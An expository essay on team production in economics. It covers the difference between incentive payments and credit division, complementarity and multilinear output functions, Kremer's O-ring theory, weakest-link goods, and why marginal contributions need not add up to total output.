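# Team output that depends on several contributors: complementarity, fixed shares and the division of credit

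## Joint output, and the two questions it raises

Team production is work in which several people's inputs combine into one result that nobody can divide into individual products. Examples are a surgical operation and a crop that one person grows on another's land. Economists and game theorists study such work because it raises two questions. The incentive question is which payments make each person contribute, and the credit question is how much of the result is due to each. People often confuse the two, as when they say that everyone should earn what they contribute, and much of the theory is about distinguishing them.

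The standard example comes from *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), in which the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked why firms exist. Two men lift heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can weigh the load at the end of the day, but no one can tell from the weight how much each man added, because neither loaded any crate by himself. Alchian and Demsetz's criterion for team production is that the effect of one input on output depends on the amount of the other (in calculus, the cross-derivative ∂²Z/∂X₁∂X₂ is not zero, where Z is output and X₁ and X₂ are the inputs). If instead Z = aX₁² + bX₂², the total is the sum of what each man produces, as when two men pack separate boxes side by side.

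Alchian and Demsetz argued that people work in teams when joint work produces enough more than separate work to cover the cost of preventing shirking. Shirking is tempting because someone who eases off enjoys all of the rest, while part of the lost output falls on a partner. Alchian and Demsetz's remedy was a specialist who monitors the others. Since the monitor can shirk too, they proposed that he keep whatever remains after the others receive their agreed pay, and they identified him as the owner of a traditional firm. The remedy works only as well as the monitor can observe effort. They noted that a foreman can direct dock workers fairly easily because lifting is visible, whereas a supervisor can learn much less by watching a lawyer prepare a case.

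### Output, effort and surplus

A *contributor* is a person, firm or other party whose input affects the joint output, such as a loader or the landowner whose field a tenant farms. The *output function* (economists also say production function) is the rule that gives the joint output for every combination of inputs. Suppose the output function for the two loaders gives 120 dollars for an afternoon if both work, 40 if only one does, since one man can move only the small boxes, and nothing if neither does.

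*Effort* is anything a contributor puts in but would rather keep back, such as hours, attention or physical work. In the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) measures the cost of effort by the smallest payment that would make the person willing to exert it. Suppose that cost is 50 dollars for each loader.

The *surplus* is output minus the total cost of effort. It is 120 − 100 = 20 dollars if both men work, 40 − 50 = −10 if one does, and zero if neither does, so the pair does best when both work. Surplus is the right target for the group because members can transfer money to each other. If another pattern of effort had a surplus larger by c, the group could switch to it, adjust everyone's pay to offset any change in their effort, and have c left over, enough for each of n members to gain c/n. This assumes that people care only about their own money and effort, and that an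 extra dollar is worth the same to each of them at any income. The second assumption is strong when contributors are poor and stakes are large.

A *fixed share* is a fraction of the revenue that the contributors agree on in advance and that stays the same whatever the revenue turns out to be. Sharecropping is the classic case. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) mentions the even split between landlord and tenant as a common arrangement. *Budget balance* requires payments to add up exactly to the output. Half shares for the two loaders satisfy it at every level of output. Shares of 40 per cent each would not, since on a full load 24 of the 120 dollars would go to neither man.

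An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no contributor gains by departing alone. Write sᵢ(x) for contributor i's pay when output is x, and vᵢ(aᵢ) for the cost of effort aᵢ. The efforts are in equilibrium if no contributor can raise sᵢ(x) − vᵢ(aᵢ) by changing aᵢ while everyone else's effort stays put. Half shares give the loaders these results:

| Who works | Output | Total cost | Surplus | What each man ends up with |
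|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 100 | 20 | 10 each |
| One | 40 | 50 | −10 | −30 for the one who works, 20 for the other |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 each |

When both work, either man can get 20 dollars instead of 10 by resting. When only one works, he would rather stop. The only equilibrium is that neither works, though both would be better off if both did. Economists call it *free riding* when people contribute less than is best for the group because others share the benefit of their effort.

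Changing the split does not help here, even if it varies with the size of the load. Both men will keep working only if each would lose at least 50 dollars in pay by resting. Those losses total 100 dollars, but output falls by only 80 when one man rests. A *principal*, an outside owner who sets the contributors' payments and keeps what is left, can solve this problem. For example, a freight company that hires the two men can pay each of them 55 dollars for a full load and nothing for anything less. A man whose partner works then clears 5 dollars by working and nothing by resting, so both working is an equilibrium. (Both resting is one too, since a man who works alone earns no bonus.) The company keeps 10 dollars from a full load and would keep all 40 from a partial one, so the payments to the men do not balance the budget. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström proved that this kind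 of difficulty is general for teams that divide all their output among themselves. His principal is useful because he can withhold money, whereas the owner in Alchian and Demsetz is useful because he monitors the workers.

### What a contract can depend on

The freight company could avoid this trouble by paying for effort directly, but usually it cannot. Both parties, and a court if necessary, can count the load on the truck, but only the man himself knows for certain how hard he pulled. The theory therefore starts from the restriction that a contract can base payments only on the joint result and whatever else the parties can check. Border assumes that even the members of the team cannot see one another's effort.

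Two separate things make it hard to infer effort from output. One is luck. In the model in Holmström's lecture, a single contributor chooses an effort e, and the payoff is x = e + ε, where ε collects market conditions, measurement errors and everything else outside the contributor's control. The principal knows the contributor's preferences well enough to predict how the contributor will respond to a given contract, but still cannot infer e from x. With one contributor and no luck, the difficulty disappears, because the principal can pay a wage when output reaches the right level and nothing otherwise.

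The other obstacle is that there are several contributors, and it remains even when luck plays no part. A load worth 40 dollars proves that one of the loaders rested but not which one, so any cut in group pay after a bad result must fall on the man who worked as well as the man who rested.

Some further evidence can sharpen it. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional signal is worth including in a contract if and only if it carries information about what the contributor did beyond what the result already carries. In his insurance example, if a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the insurer should make the householder bear a fixed part of any loss and cover the rest, because the size of the loss is no evidence about the precautions. For the loaders, a camera over the loading bay adds information about what each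 one did, but a second count of the same boxes does not.

### Why paying people and crediting them are different tasks

A camera would show the company who worked, but not how much of the 120 dollars is due to each man when both worked. The difference between these two questions is easier to see when the contributors differ.

Suppose a writer and an illustrator make a book together. All sums are in thousands of dollars. The illustrated book brings in 120, while the text alone would bring in 30 and the drawings alone nothing. The writing costs the writer 20 in effort, and the drawings, which take months, cost the illustrator 70. The joint book yields a surplus of 30, against 10 for the text alone, so it is worth making.

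A publisher, acting as principal, offers the writer 35 and the illustrator 75, payable only on delivery of the finished book, and keeps 10. The writer clears 15, more than the 10 she could make alone, and the illustrator clears 5, when alone he would make nothing. Neither gains by backing out, so these payments answer the incentive question. But 35 to 75 would be a very odd division of credit. The writer could have produced something alone and the illustrator could not, so 120 is lost if she withdraws and 90 if he does. Her contribution is at least as large as his on every comparison that the output function allows, yet he gets more than twice as much because drawing is slow.

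The Shapley value, a widely used rule for dividing credit, averages what each person adds over the possible orders of joining. Here it gives the writer 75 and the illustrator 45. If the publisher paid those sums, the illustrator would be 25 short of his costs and would decline, so there would be no illustrated book and no 120 to divide.

The credit question concerns what each person's input did to the result. The illustrator's drawings would have done the same for the book if they had taken him only an afternoon. One could reasonably argue that he deserves more credit because he gave up more, but that is a view about how to reward sacrifice fairly.

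The answers to the two questions depend on some of the same facts. In *Contracts for Teams Under Imperfect Observability*, Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024) study a principal who sees only outcomes that depend partly on the team's output and partly on chance. They find that the best contract pays people in proportion to their own productivity and to how far their work complements that of productive colleagues. Both are properties of the output function, which any serious rule for dividing credit must also take into account. But the contract's purpose is to get work done at an acceptable price, and the wage it sets need not measure what the person brought about.

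There is also an old doubt about whether the credit question has an answer. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill considered whether nature or labour does more in farming and in manufacture. He thought that where both are indispensable, it is meaningless to assign so much of the product to one and so much to the other. One might as well ask which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six contributes more to thirty. Mill is right that the two amounts cannot be found by measurement. But we can still choose a division on stated grounds, for instance that contributors whose positions are interchangeable should receive equal credit, which would give each half of the scissors half the credit. The issue between Mill and those who propose rules for dividing credit is whether such principles are adequate in less symmetrical cases.

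### Where the term "credit assignment" comes from

Much recent writing on the credit question borrows a term from artificial intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1961 about the "credit-assignment problem" for learning machines. A chess program makes a vast number of decisions during a game but gets only one result, a win or a loss, so it is hard to tell which decisions deserve the credit. Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth. He thought this works only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that machines built that way can solve only easy problems.

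Minsky's example of failure was a 1950s machine meant to learn to write very short computer programs. Whenever a program succeeded, the machine credited each instruction separately. It learned some trivial tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky concluded that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. The case closely resembles that of the two loaders, since a single instruction, like a single loader, adds little or nothing alone.

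Minsky had a single machine in mind, but researchers later applied the term to teams. In their 1999 textbook chapter *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sen and Weiss noted that the problem had traditionally been associated with stand-alone systems, and they split the version for several machines into two parts. The first is to decide how much each machine's action contributed to a change in overall performance. The second is to decide which of that machine's internal inferences and decisions led to the action. A NASA paper that Kagan Tumer co-wrote similarly distinguishes "temporal" credit assignment, which traces a final outcome back to actions at particular times, from "structural" credit assignment, which judges, for example, one player's role in a robot soccer team's win. Dividing credit for team output involves only the structural kind.

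In teams of learning programs, the credit question can remain even when the economist's incentive question hardly arises. *COSAC* (2026) deals with programs that act in a fixed order and receive one reward for the whole team. Each program's only goal is the team's success, and it bears no private cost of effort, so none gains by holding back. But the single reward does not determine how much each program contributed, and each needs some estimate of its own part in order to improve. Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a dictionary between game theory and the study of machines that learn from rewards, lists the Shapley value and credit assignment among several learners as counterparts.

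Some researchers avoid having to divide a shared reward. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) describes a method that builds on a separate local reward for each program, whereas most methods start from the team's reward and divide it. An employer who pays two packers by the box does much the same. This approach requires each contributor to produce something that can be rewarded separately, which men lifting a crate together do not.

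## Complementarity and multilinear output functions

A loader who joins a working partner raises output from 40 dollars to 120, a gain of 80, while one who starts work alone adds only 40. The gap between those gains, 40 dollars, is the *cross-difference* of their efforts. For any two inputs it equals

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither),

where f is the output function. Two inputs are *complements* if their cross-difference is positive, so that each adds more when there is more of the other. They are substitutes if it is negative. Two packers filling separate boxes have a cross-difference of zero. If inputs vary continuously, the sign of the cross-derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b replaces the sign of the cross-difference. Alchian and Demsetz required only that this derivative not be zero, so their definition of team production also covers people who get in each other's way.

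With more than two contributors, we have to consider a person's *marginal contribution* to each possible group, which is the group's output with that person minus its output without them. An output function is *supermodular* if a person's marginal contribution never falls when others join the group. In *Combinatorial Contract Design*, Feldman (2025) writes this condition as f(j | T) ≥ f(j | S) for every group S inside a group T and every person j outside T, where f(j | S) is j's marginal contribution to S. Reversing the inequality gives a *submodular* function.

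Complementarity holds if every two contributors have a cross-difference of at least zero, whichever of the others are at work. This is because we can build the larger group T from S by adding one member at a time, and if no single addition lowers j's marginal contribution, no sequence of additions does. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) state the counterpart for players' payoffs when actions vary continuously, which is that no cross-derivative may be negative.

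### Output as a sum of group terms

A *multilinear output function* is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the product of one group's inputs. The loaders' output fits the function 40a + 40b + 40ab, where a and b are the two men's inputs, from 0 for resting to 1 for working the whole afternoon. The first two terms are what each man would produce alone, and the third adds output only to the extent that both work. The function is called multilinear because output is linear in each person's input when everyone else's is fixed.

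The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed how to get such a function from *coalition values*, the amounts that each subset of the contributors would produce without the rest. Three people's possible inputs fill a cube whose eight corners are the eight ways for each person to take part fully or stay away. The multilinear extension that Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, defined is linear in each input and equals the coalition value at every corner. Giménez and Puente, in *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value*, write it as

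f(x) = Σ_S v(S) · ∏_{i in S} xᵢ · ∏_{j not in S} (1 − xⱼ),

where v(S) is the value of group S and the sum runs over all groups. One way to understand the formula is to let xᵢ be the probability that person i turns up, independently of the others. The two products then multiply to the probability that exactly the members of S turn up, and f is the expected output. No other multilinear function has the same corner values, because n people form 2ⁿ groups (counting the empty one) and a multilinear function has 2ⁿ coefficients. Owen used the extension to compute values of large games, including the Shapley value.

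Multiplying out the formula gives the coefficient of each group. For a pair it is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B). For a trio it is

v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C).

The signs keep alternating for larger groups. Each group's coefficient is its *group dividend*, the part of its value that appears only when all its members are present, after subtracting what its subgroups account for.

If no group of two or more has a negative dividend, the function is supermodular. With three people, the cross-derivative with respect to a and b is the dividend of the pair plus c times the dividend of the trio, because terms that lack either a or b vanish. Neither part can be negative. The same argument works for any number of people.

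The converse holds for two people but fails for three. Suppose climbers are lowering sacks down a cliff, and one of them must stay at the top to mind the rope. One climber gets no sacks down, two get one down, and three get two down. The first to arrive adds nothing, and the second and third add one sack each, so nobody adds less to a larger group, and the function is supermodular. But each of the three pairs has a dividend of 1. These add up to 3, but the total output is only 2, so the trio's dividend is −1, and the function is ab + ac + bc − abc. The cross-derivative for the first two climbers is 1 − c. It falls from 1 to 0 as the third climber joins, so the first two depend less on each other but never become substitutes.

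A negative dividend can also reflect real redundancy. Giménez and Puente give the example of a motion that needs 68 votes to pass, where the three largest of seven voters hold 50, 21 and 20. The trio's dividend is again −1, but here the largest voter needs only one of the other two, so when the largest voter is present, those two are substitutes and the second to join adds nothing. The dividend alone doesn't distinguish this case from that of the climbers, so one has to check the cross-differences.

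Multilinear functions imply that eight hours of drawing add exactly twice as much output as four, which is false if the illustrator tires. We can sometimes fix this by measuring the amount of drawing done instead of the hours spent. Tiredness then appears in the cost of effort, because each further drawing takes longer. *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects* (Ray, Baland and Dagnelie) makes the opposite change, moving rising effort costs into the output function. Changing the unit works only if tiredness affects every term of the output function in the same way.

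### Ann, Ben and Cho

Suppose that Ann writes a computer game, Ben draws it and Cho markets it. In thousands of dollars, their output function is

f = 10a + 20ab + 60abc.

Ann can sell a text-only version for 10. Ben's drawings raise that to 30. Cho's marketing does nothing for the text-only version, but it triples the sales of the illustrated one. These are the coalition values:

| Who takes part | Value |
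|---|---|
| Ann | 10 |
| Ann and Ben | 30 |
| Ann and Cho | 10 |
| Ann, Ben and Cho | 90 |
| Any other group | 0 |

Ann and Ben's dividend is 30 − 10 − 0 = 20, and Ann and Cho's is 10 − 10 − 0 = 0. The trio's is 90 − 30 − 10 − 0 + 10 + 0 + 0 = 60. None is negative, so the function is supermodular.

The case of Ben and Cho shows why the definition considers every group of other people. Without Ann, they produce nothing, either alone or together, so their cross-difference is zero. With Ann at work, it is 90 − 30 − 10 + 10 = 60, so they are strong complements only when she is there.

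The function also covers partial effort. If Ann and Cho do all their work and Ben does half of his, output is 10 + 10 + 30 = 50. If all three do half, it is 5 + 5 + 7.5 = 17.5. Under the probability reading, each person then turns up half the time, so 17.5 is also the average of the eight coalition values.

Many models leave out terms like 60abc. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, begin their applications with a function that has one term for each person and one for each pair, which is standard in research on networks. They then turn to other functions for teams whose complementarity lies in the whole group. A function with only individual and pair terms could not reproduce the eight values above. Ann's own term accounts for 10 of the 90, so the pairs' dividends would have to supply the other 80, but they add up to only 20.

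### Complementarity and increasing returns

When all three contributors halve their effort, output falls by four fifths. This more than proportionate fall shows increasing returns to scale, which are different from complementarity. Returns to scale describe how output changes when every input changes in the same proportion.

The output function (a + b)² has a cross-derivative of 2, so the inputs are complements by the definition above. But output depends only on the total a + b, so one person working a double shift produces as much as two people working one shift each. The cross-derivative is positive because output grows with the square of the total. With a square root instead, the inputs are just as interchangeable but the cross-derivative is negative.

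The function min(a, b), the smaller of the two inputs, has constant returns to scale, since doubling both inputs doubles output. But if there is one unit of each, a second unit of a adds no output without a second unit of b, as with left and right shoes.

Coalition values alone can fail to show whether two people need each other. If Ann works a shifts and Ben works b, an output of (a + b)² is 1 when either works one shift alone and 4 when each works one, so its multilinear extension is a + b + 2ab. A pair whose members do need each other could have the same values, because the values cover at most one shift per person and leave out whether a second shift from Ann could replace Ben's.

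### From perfect substitutes to the minimum

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. Suppose a firm produces a fixed output from inputs a and b at the lowest possible cost. If the price of a rises by one per cent relative to that of b, the elasticity is the percentage by which the firm's ratio of b to a rises.

Economists often assume that this elasticity is the same at every combination of inputs. With two equally important inputs and constant returns to scale, the output function is then

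f = (½aʳ + ½bʳ)^(1/r).

The firm sets the ratio of the marginal product of a to that of b, which is (b/a)^(1−r), equal to the price of a relative to b. A one per cent rise in this relative price therefore raises b/a by 1/(1−r) per cent, so the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−r). The table gives the output from three ways of splitting five units of effort.

| r | Elasticity | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 4 | 0 and 5 |
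|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| approaching 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| approaching −∞ (the minimum) | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

As r approaches zero, the formula approaches √(ab), an example of the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs. An unequal split reduces output more as the elasticity falls. When the elasticity is one or less, neither person can produce anything without the other.

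Real projects fall at different points on this scale. Ray and colleagues put lobbying near the top because its effect typically depends on the total money given, whoever gives it. They place irrigation maintenance lower, since a farmer who clears the silt from his own stretch of channel gains little if the others leave theirs blocked.

To allow for other returns to scale, we can raise the bracket to the power s/r instead of 1/r, so that doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2ˢ. The cross-derivative then has the same sign as s − r. With constant returns (s = 1), it is positive for every finite elasticity. For (a + b)², where s = 2 and r = 1, the cross-derivative is positive although the inputs are perfect substitutes. With s = 0.4 and r = 0.5 it is negative, so each person's effort lowers the return to the other's, even though the inputs are imperfect substitutes.

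Writers on the subject use "complementarity" for both positive cross-effects and a low elasticity of substitution. Ray and colleagues, whose model has diminishing returns to scale, use it in the second sense. From here on, "complements" always refers to positive cross-effects.

### The scale on which output is measured

A weakness of defining complementarity by positive cross-effects is that the result depends on how output is measured. Suppose output is ab and each input can be 1 or 2. The four input combinations give outputs of 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the cross-difference is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. If we measure output by its base-2 logarithm instead, the figures become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the cross-difference is zero. The same happens with any Cobb-Douglas function, because the logarithm of a product of powers is a sum with a separate term for each input.

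Taking the logarithm of ab changes neither the work nor the elasticity of substitution, because the same combinations of inputs still give equal output. It removes the complementarity only if both inputs are always positive, since zero has no logarithm. For min(a, b), no relabelling that preserves the order of outputs removes the complementarity. If both inputs start at the same low level, raising one alone leaves output unchanged on any scale, while raising both increases it.

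When contributors share money, dollars are the natural scale because each person's gain from working is in dollars. When the output is a test score or a quality rating, there may be no reason to prefer the score to its logarithm, and whether two people's inputs are complements can depend on that choice. Vives and Vravosinos mention weaker versions of supermodularity that depend only on the ranking of outcomes. These avoid the problem, but they cannot be tested with cross-derivatives, and the sum of two functions that satisfy them may not satisfy them.

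### Kremer's O-ring function

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after cold weather caused one kind of component, its O-ring seals, to malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after them an output function for work in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. Leaving out capital, expected output is

n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ,

where n is the number of tasks, B is output per worker if everything goes right, and qᵢ is the skill of the worker on task i. Skill is the fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's part on average. A skill of 0.95 may mean a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product, or work that always takes 5 per cent off its value. Mistakes by different workers are independent. In the terms used above, this is a multilinear function with a single term.

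Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, all of which must be done right. If each worker gets their task right 99 per cent of the time, 90.4 per cent of the products are good, because 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904. If each worker is right 95 per cent of the time, only 59.9 per cent are good. A 4 per cent difference in skill thus becomes a 51 per cent difference in output, and with a hundred tasks the more skilled firm would produce about sixty times as much. A firm cannot make up for this by hiring more people for the same task, since Kremer assumes that several less skilled workers cannot replace one more skilled worker.

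The function predicts that workers of similar skill work together. Suppose a perfect product is worth 100,000 dollars and a firm is filling its tenth post. Replacing a 95 per cent worker with a 99 per cent worker adds 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.99⁹, or about 3,650 dollars per product, if the other nine are 99 per cent workers. It adds only 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.95⁹, or about 2,520 dollars, if they are 95 per cent workers. The firm with the better staff can therefore outbid the other for the better worker, and this continues until each firm employs only one kind. Total output is also higher when workers are sorted this way. Two firms that each employ five workers of each kind make 1.472 good products for every two they start, compared with 1.503 for two sorted firms.

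This prediction needs positive cross-effects but not increasing returns. Kremer shows that firms still match people of similar skill when output rises less than proportionately with the skill of the whole workforce, provided that the cross-derivative is positive and the tasks are equally sensitive to skill. Small differences in skill then no longer produce large differences in output. Output should be measured in dollars because firms bid in dollars. The sum of the logarithms of the two firms' outputs would be the same however the workers sorted themselves.

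Kremer also describes a case in which the prediction reverses. If two pilots fly an aircraft and either can take over from the other, a flight fails only if both do. The chance of success is q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂, whose cross-derivative is −1. Suppose two pilots are reliable 99 per cent of the time and two others 95 per cent of the time. If pilots of equal reliability fly together, one crew fails on 1 flight in 10,000 and the other on 25. If each crew has one pilot of each kind, each crew fails on 5, so mixing cuts total failures from 26 to 10. Unequal roles also complicate the matching. If an orchestra depends more on its violinist than on its cellist, the second-best musician might contribute most as cellist in the best orchestra or as violinist in the next best.

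As evidence, Kremer points to patterns that fit the theory. For instance, secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, as they would if the most skilled secretaries worked with the most skilled bankers. He grants that each pattern has other possible explanations, such as pressure for equal treatment within a firm. The patterns make the function plausible but do not establish how strong the complementarity is in any particular kind of work.

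### Weakest link and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew attention to two other ways in which individual efforts can combine. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the result is the smallest contribution. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the height of the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected. Similarly, a convoy that stays together can go no faster than its slowest ship. Under the *best-shot* rule, the result is the largest contribution, as when several architects submit designs and the town builds only the best one.

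The weakest-link and best-shot rules are the extremes of the family with constant elasticity of substitution. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, obtain the weakest link by letting r go to minus infinity and the best shot by letting it go to plus infinity. Because min(a, b) + max(a, b) = a + b, the cross-differences of the two rules are equal in size and opposite in sign. Contributions are complements under the weakest-link rule and substitutes under the best-shot rule. With three people, the multilinear extension of the best-shot rule is a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc, so the trio has a positive dividend although the inputs are substitutes, the reverse of the climbers' case.

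People have less reason to free ride under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who contributes too little lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. Under the best-shot rule, one good effort makes the others unnecessary. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments in which people contributed in sequence. As the theory predicts, free riding was least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule.

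When every task is either done perfectly or ruined, the weakest-link rule and Kremer's O-ring function both give full output if everyone succeeds and nothing otherwise. The O-ring product is the multilinear extension of the minimum, and the two differ when tasks are done imperfectly but not ruined. If ten people each work to 95 per cent of the ideal standard, the weakest-link rule gives 95 per cent of full output and the O-ring function gives 60 per cent. Raising one of the ten to 99 per cent changes nothing under the weakest-link rule but adds about 2.5 percentage points under Kremer's. The difference matters when models borrow his idea. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila, 2026) cites the O-ring theory for a firm divided into modules, such as the stages of an assembly line, but it adds efforts within a module and takes the minimum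 across modules. One worker can then stand in for another at the same stage, and extra effort at any stage but the slowest adds nothing to output.

Brooks objects that Anarchia is not really a weakest-link case, because nothing stops an islander from building a dyke around the whole of her own land. Suppose the island is a square and two people each own half. Each has a shoreline as long as two sides of the square, and a wall across the middle would add a third. An islander whose neighbour does nothing can protect herself by building three sides instead of two. If she does, the neighbour needs to build only two, since her inner wall protects him as well. Separate protection takes five sides of dyke in all, one more than joint protection.

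The minimum rule still holds for the convoy, but the objection changes how much the neighbours gain from cooperating. On the weakest-link account, an islander acting alone has no protection, while on Brooks's account she can have full protection for 50% more in building costs. A coalition's value should therefore be what the group would achieve by its best available plan without the others, which may differ from its part in the joint plan.

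## Marginal contributions, and why they do not add up to the output

The most direct way to measure a person's part in joint work is to ask what the team would lose without them. That loss is their *marginal contribution to the full team*:

Mᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i),

where N is the whole team and v gives the coalition values. Take the computer game that Ann writes, Ben draws and Cho markets, which brings in 90 thousand dollars. Without Ann there is no game, so her marginal contribution is 90 − 0 = 90. Without Ben, Ann sells the text-only version for 10, so his is 80. Without Cho, the other two earn 30, so hers is 60. Each figure is right, yet they add up to 230. All three people could put their figures on a CV without lying, and an employer who added them up would think the game had earned more than two and a half times what it did.

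### Too much and too little

The sum is too large because it counts joint output several times. The 90 is the sum of Ann's own 10, the pair's 20 and the trio's 60. The team loses all of this if Ann leaves, the 20 and the 60 if Ben leaves, and the 60 if Cho leaves. Adding up the losses counts the 60 three times, the 20 twice and the 10 once, which makes 230. In general,

Σᵢ Mᵢ = Σ_S |S| · d(S),

where d(S) is the dividend of group S and |S| is the number of its members.

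If contributions are complements, the sum of marginal contributions is at least the output. Suppose the contributors join one at a time, starting from an empty team that produces nothing. The amounts they add on joining total the full output. In the order Ann, Ben, Cho, these amounts are 10, 20 and 60. If the output function is supermodular, each person's marginal contribution to the full team is at least what they added to the smaller group they joined, so the sum is at least the output. If the function is submodular, the sum is at most the output. The sum equals the output when every cross-difference is zero, as with packers filling separate boxes. For two people, the sum minus the output is exactly their cross-difference. Each loader's marginal contribution is 80 dollars, so the sum is 160 dollars, which exceeds the output of 120 by 40.

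Marginal contributions can add up to less than the output, as in the example of the town that chooses between two architects. If one design is worth 100 and the other 90, losing the better one lowers the building's value by 10, and losing the other does not change it. The marginal contributions add up to 10, although the building is worth 100. If the designs are equally good, both marginal contributions are zero.

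Many tasks combine the two patterns. When a job takes exactly four people, there is no output until the fourth arrives, and a fifth adds nothing. In a team of four, each member's marginal contribution is the whole output, so the contributions sum to four times the output. In a team of five, each member's marginal contribution is zero. The output function is neither supermodular nor submodular, so the sum can be more or less than the output. Votes work the same way. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes a debater who wins by the votes of two judges out of three. The debater and both of those judges are each fully responsible for the win, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. If the third judge had also voted for the debater, no single judge's vote would have changed the result.

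### When the shares add up exactly

Economists met the adding-up problem when they tried to explain how income is divided among workers, landowners and lenders. According to the theory that became popular in the 1890s, competing firms pay each unit of an input its *marginal product*, the extra output from one more small unit. An input's share of the product is then its marginal product times its quantity, but it was unclear whether these shares would add up to the whole product. Wicksteed argued in *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution* (1894) that they do if returns to scale are constant.

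The argument is short. Raise every input by one per cent. With constant returns, output P also rises by one per cent. For small changes, this rise is the sum of what the extra one per cent of each input would add separately. If the team uses A units of one input and B of another, the separate additions are one per cent of A · ∂P/∂A and one per cent of B · ∂P/∂B. Multiplying by a hundred gives

A · ∂P/∂A + B · ∂P/∂B = P,

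and further inputs simply add further terms. Flux, in *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed’s Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws*, pointed out that this is an equation of the mathematician Leonhard Euler, so well known that he saw no need to prove it.

Suppose that 100 hours of labour on 100 acres of land yield √(100 × 100) = 100 sacks of grain. One more hour or one more acre would add about half a sack. If every hour and every acre receives half a sack, labour and land get 50 sacks each and nothing is left over. But removing all the labour or all the land would leave no grain, so each has a marginal contribution of 100 sacks, for a total of 200. The totals differ because removing one hour out of 100 reduces output by about half a sack, whereas removing the last remaining hour reduces it by ten. Euler's equation applies the lower rate to every hour. It is consistent with the rule that the marginal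 contributions of complements add up to at least the output, because that rule is about removing a contributor's whole input.

This does not help Ann's team. In a multilinear output function, each person's marginal product does not depend on the amount of their own input, so marginal product times input equals their whole marginal contribution, and the total is again 230. The function has increasing returns. If doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2ˢ, the payments add up to s times the output, so they would total twice the output with s = 2 and leave half of it over with s = ½.

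Wicksteed acknowledged how much he had assumed. Repeating the physical conditions of a wheat harvest exactly will repeat the harvest, but he called this a truism without economic significance, since a firm pays its inputs out of revenue. A monopolist who doubles production must lower the price to sell it all, so revenue does not double and the shares need not add up to it. A firm with a small part of a competitive market barely affects the price, so the result is approximately true. He also noted that some inputs come only in large units, such as the whole working year of a high-class businessman. Lionel Robbins wrote in his foreword to the 1932 reprint that Wicksteed later grew dissatisfied with his proof, partly because of criticism from the economists Edgeworth and Pareto, though he never withdrew the proposition.

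*Economic essays*, a volume in honour of the American economist John Bates Clark, cites Euler's law to answer the charge that crediting individuals leads to double counting. It concedes that without constant returns the sum of individual contributions may differ from total output. This exception matters a great deal for small teams. A farm can hire one more hour of labour, but Ann's team cannot keep adding one per cent more of Ann, Ben and Cho.

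### What a marginal product entitles people to

Clark is the economist most often associated with the idea that everyone deserves their marginal product. *The Distribution of Wealth* (Clark 1908, first published in 1899) held that a natural law governs incomes and that, without friction, it would give each contributor to production exactly the wealth they create. But Fiorito and Vatiero found that Clark never explicitly called productivity an adequate standard of justice, and that he even asked whether it is just, in the highest sense, to give a man his product. They add that his frequent praise for the honesty of the system leaves little doubt that he leaned towards thinking it is.

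Clark's argument is weakest where it moves from "paid their marginal product" to "paid what they created". If the landowner in the grain example has 400 acres instead of 100, the marginal product of an hour's labour doubles from half a sack to a whole one, though the labourers do nothing different. If 300 more hours of labour arrive instead, it falls to a quarter of a sack. Clark's defenders can answer that an hour creates less when there is less land to go with it. That is true of an additional hour, but then "create" means only "add, given what everyone else has contributed". Inferring that a labourer deserves less when a stranger turns up to work requires a further argument.

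Mill argued that land commands a rent because its quantity is limited, and that anyone who could monopolize the air could charge for it too. This is a reason to separate price from contribution, since a high marginal product can show that an input is scarce and that someone controls it without showing that the owner did much.

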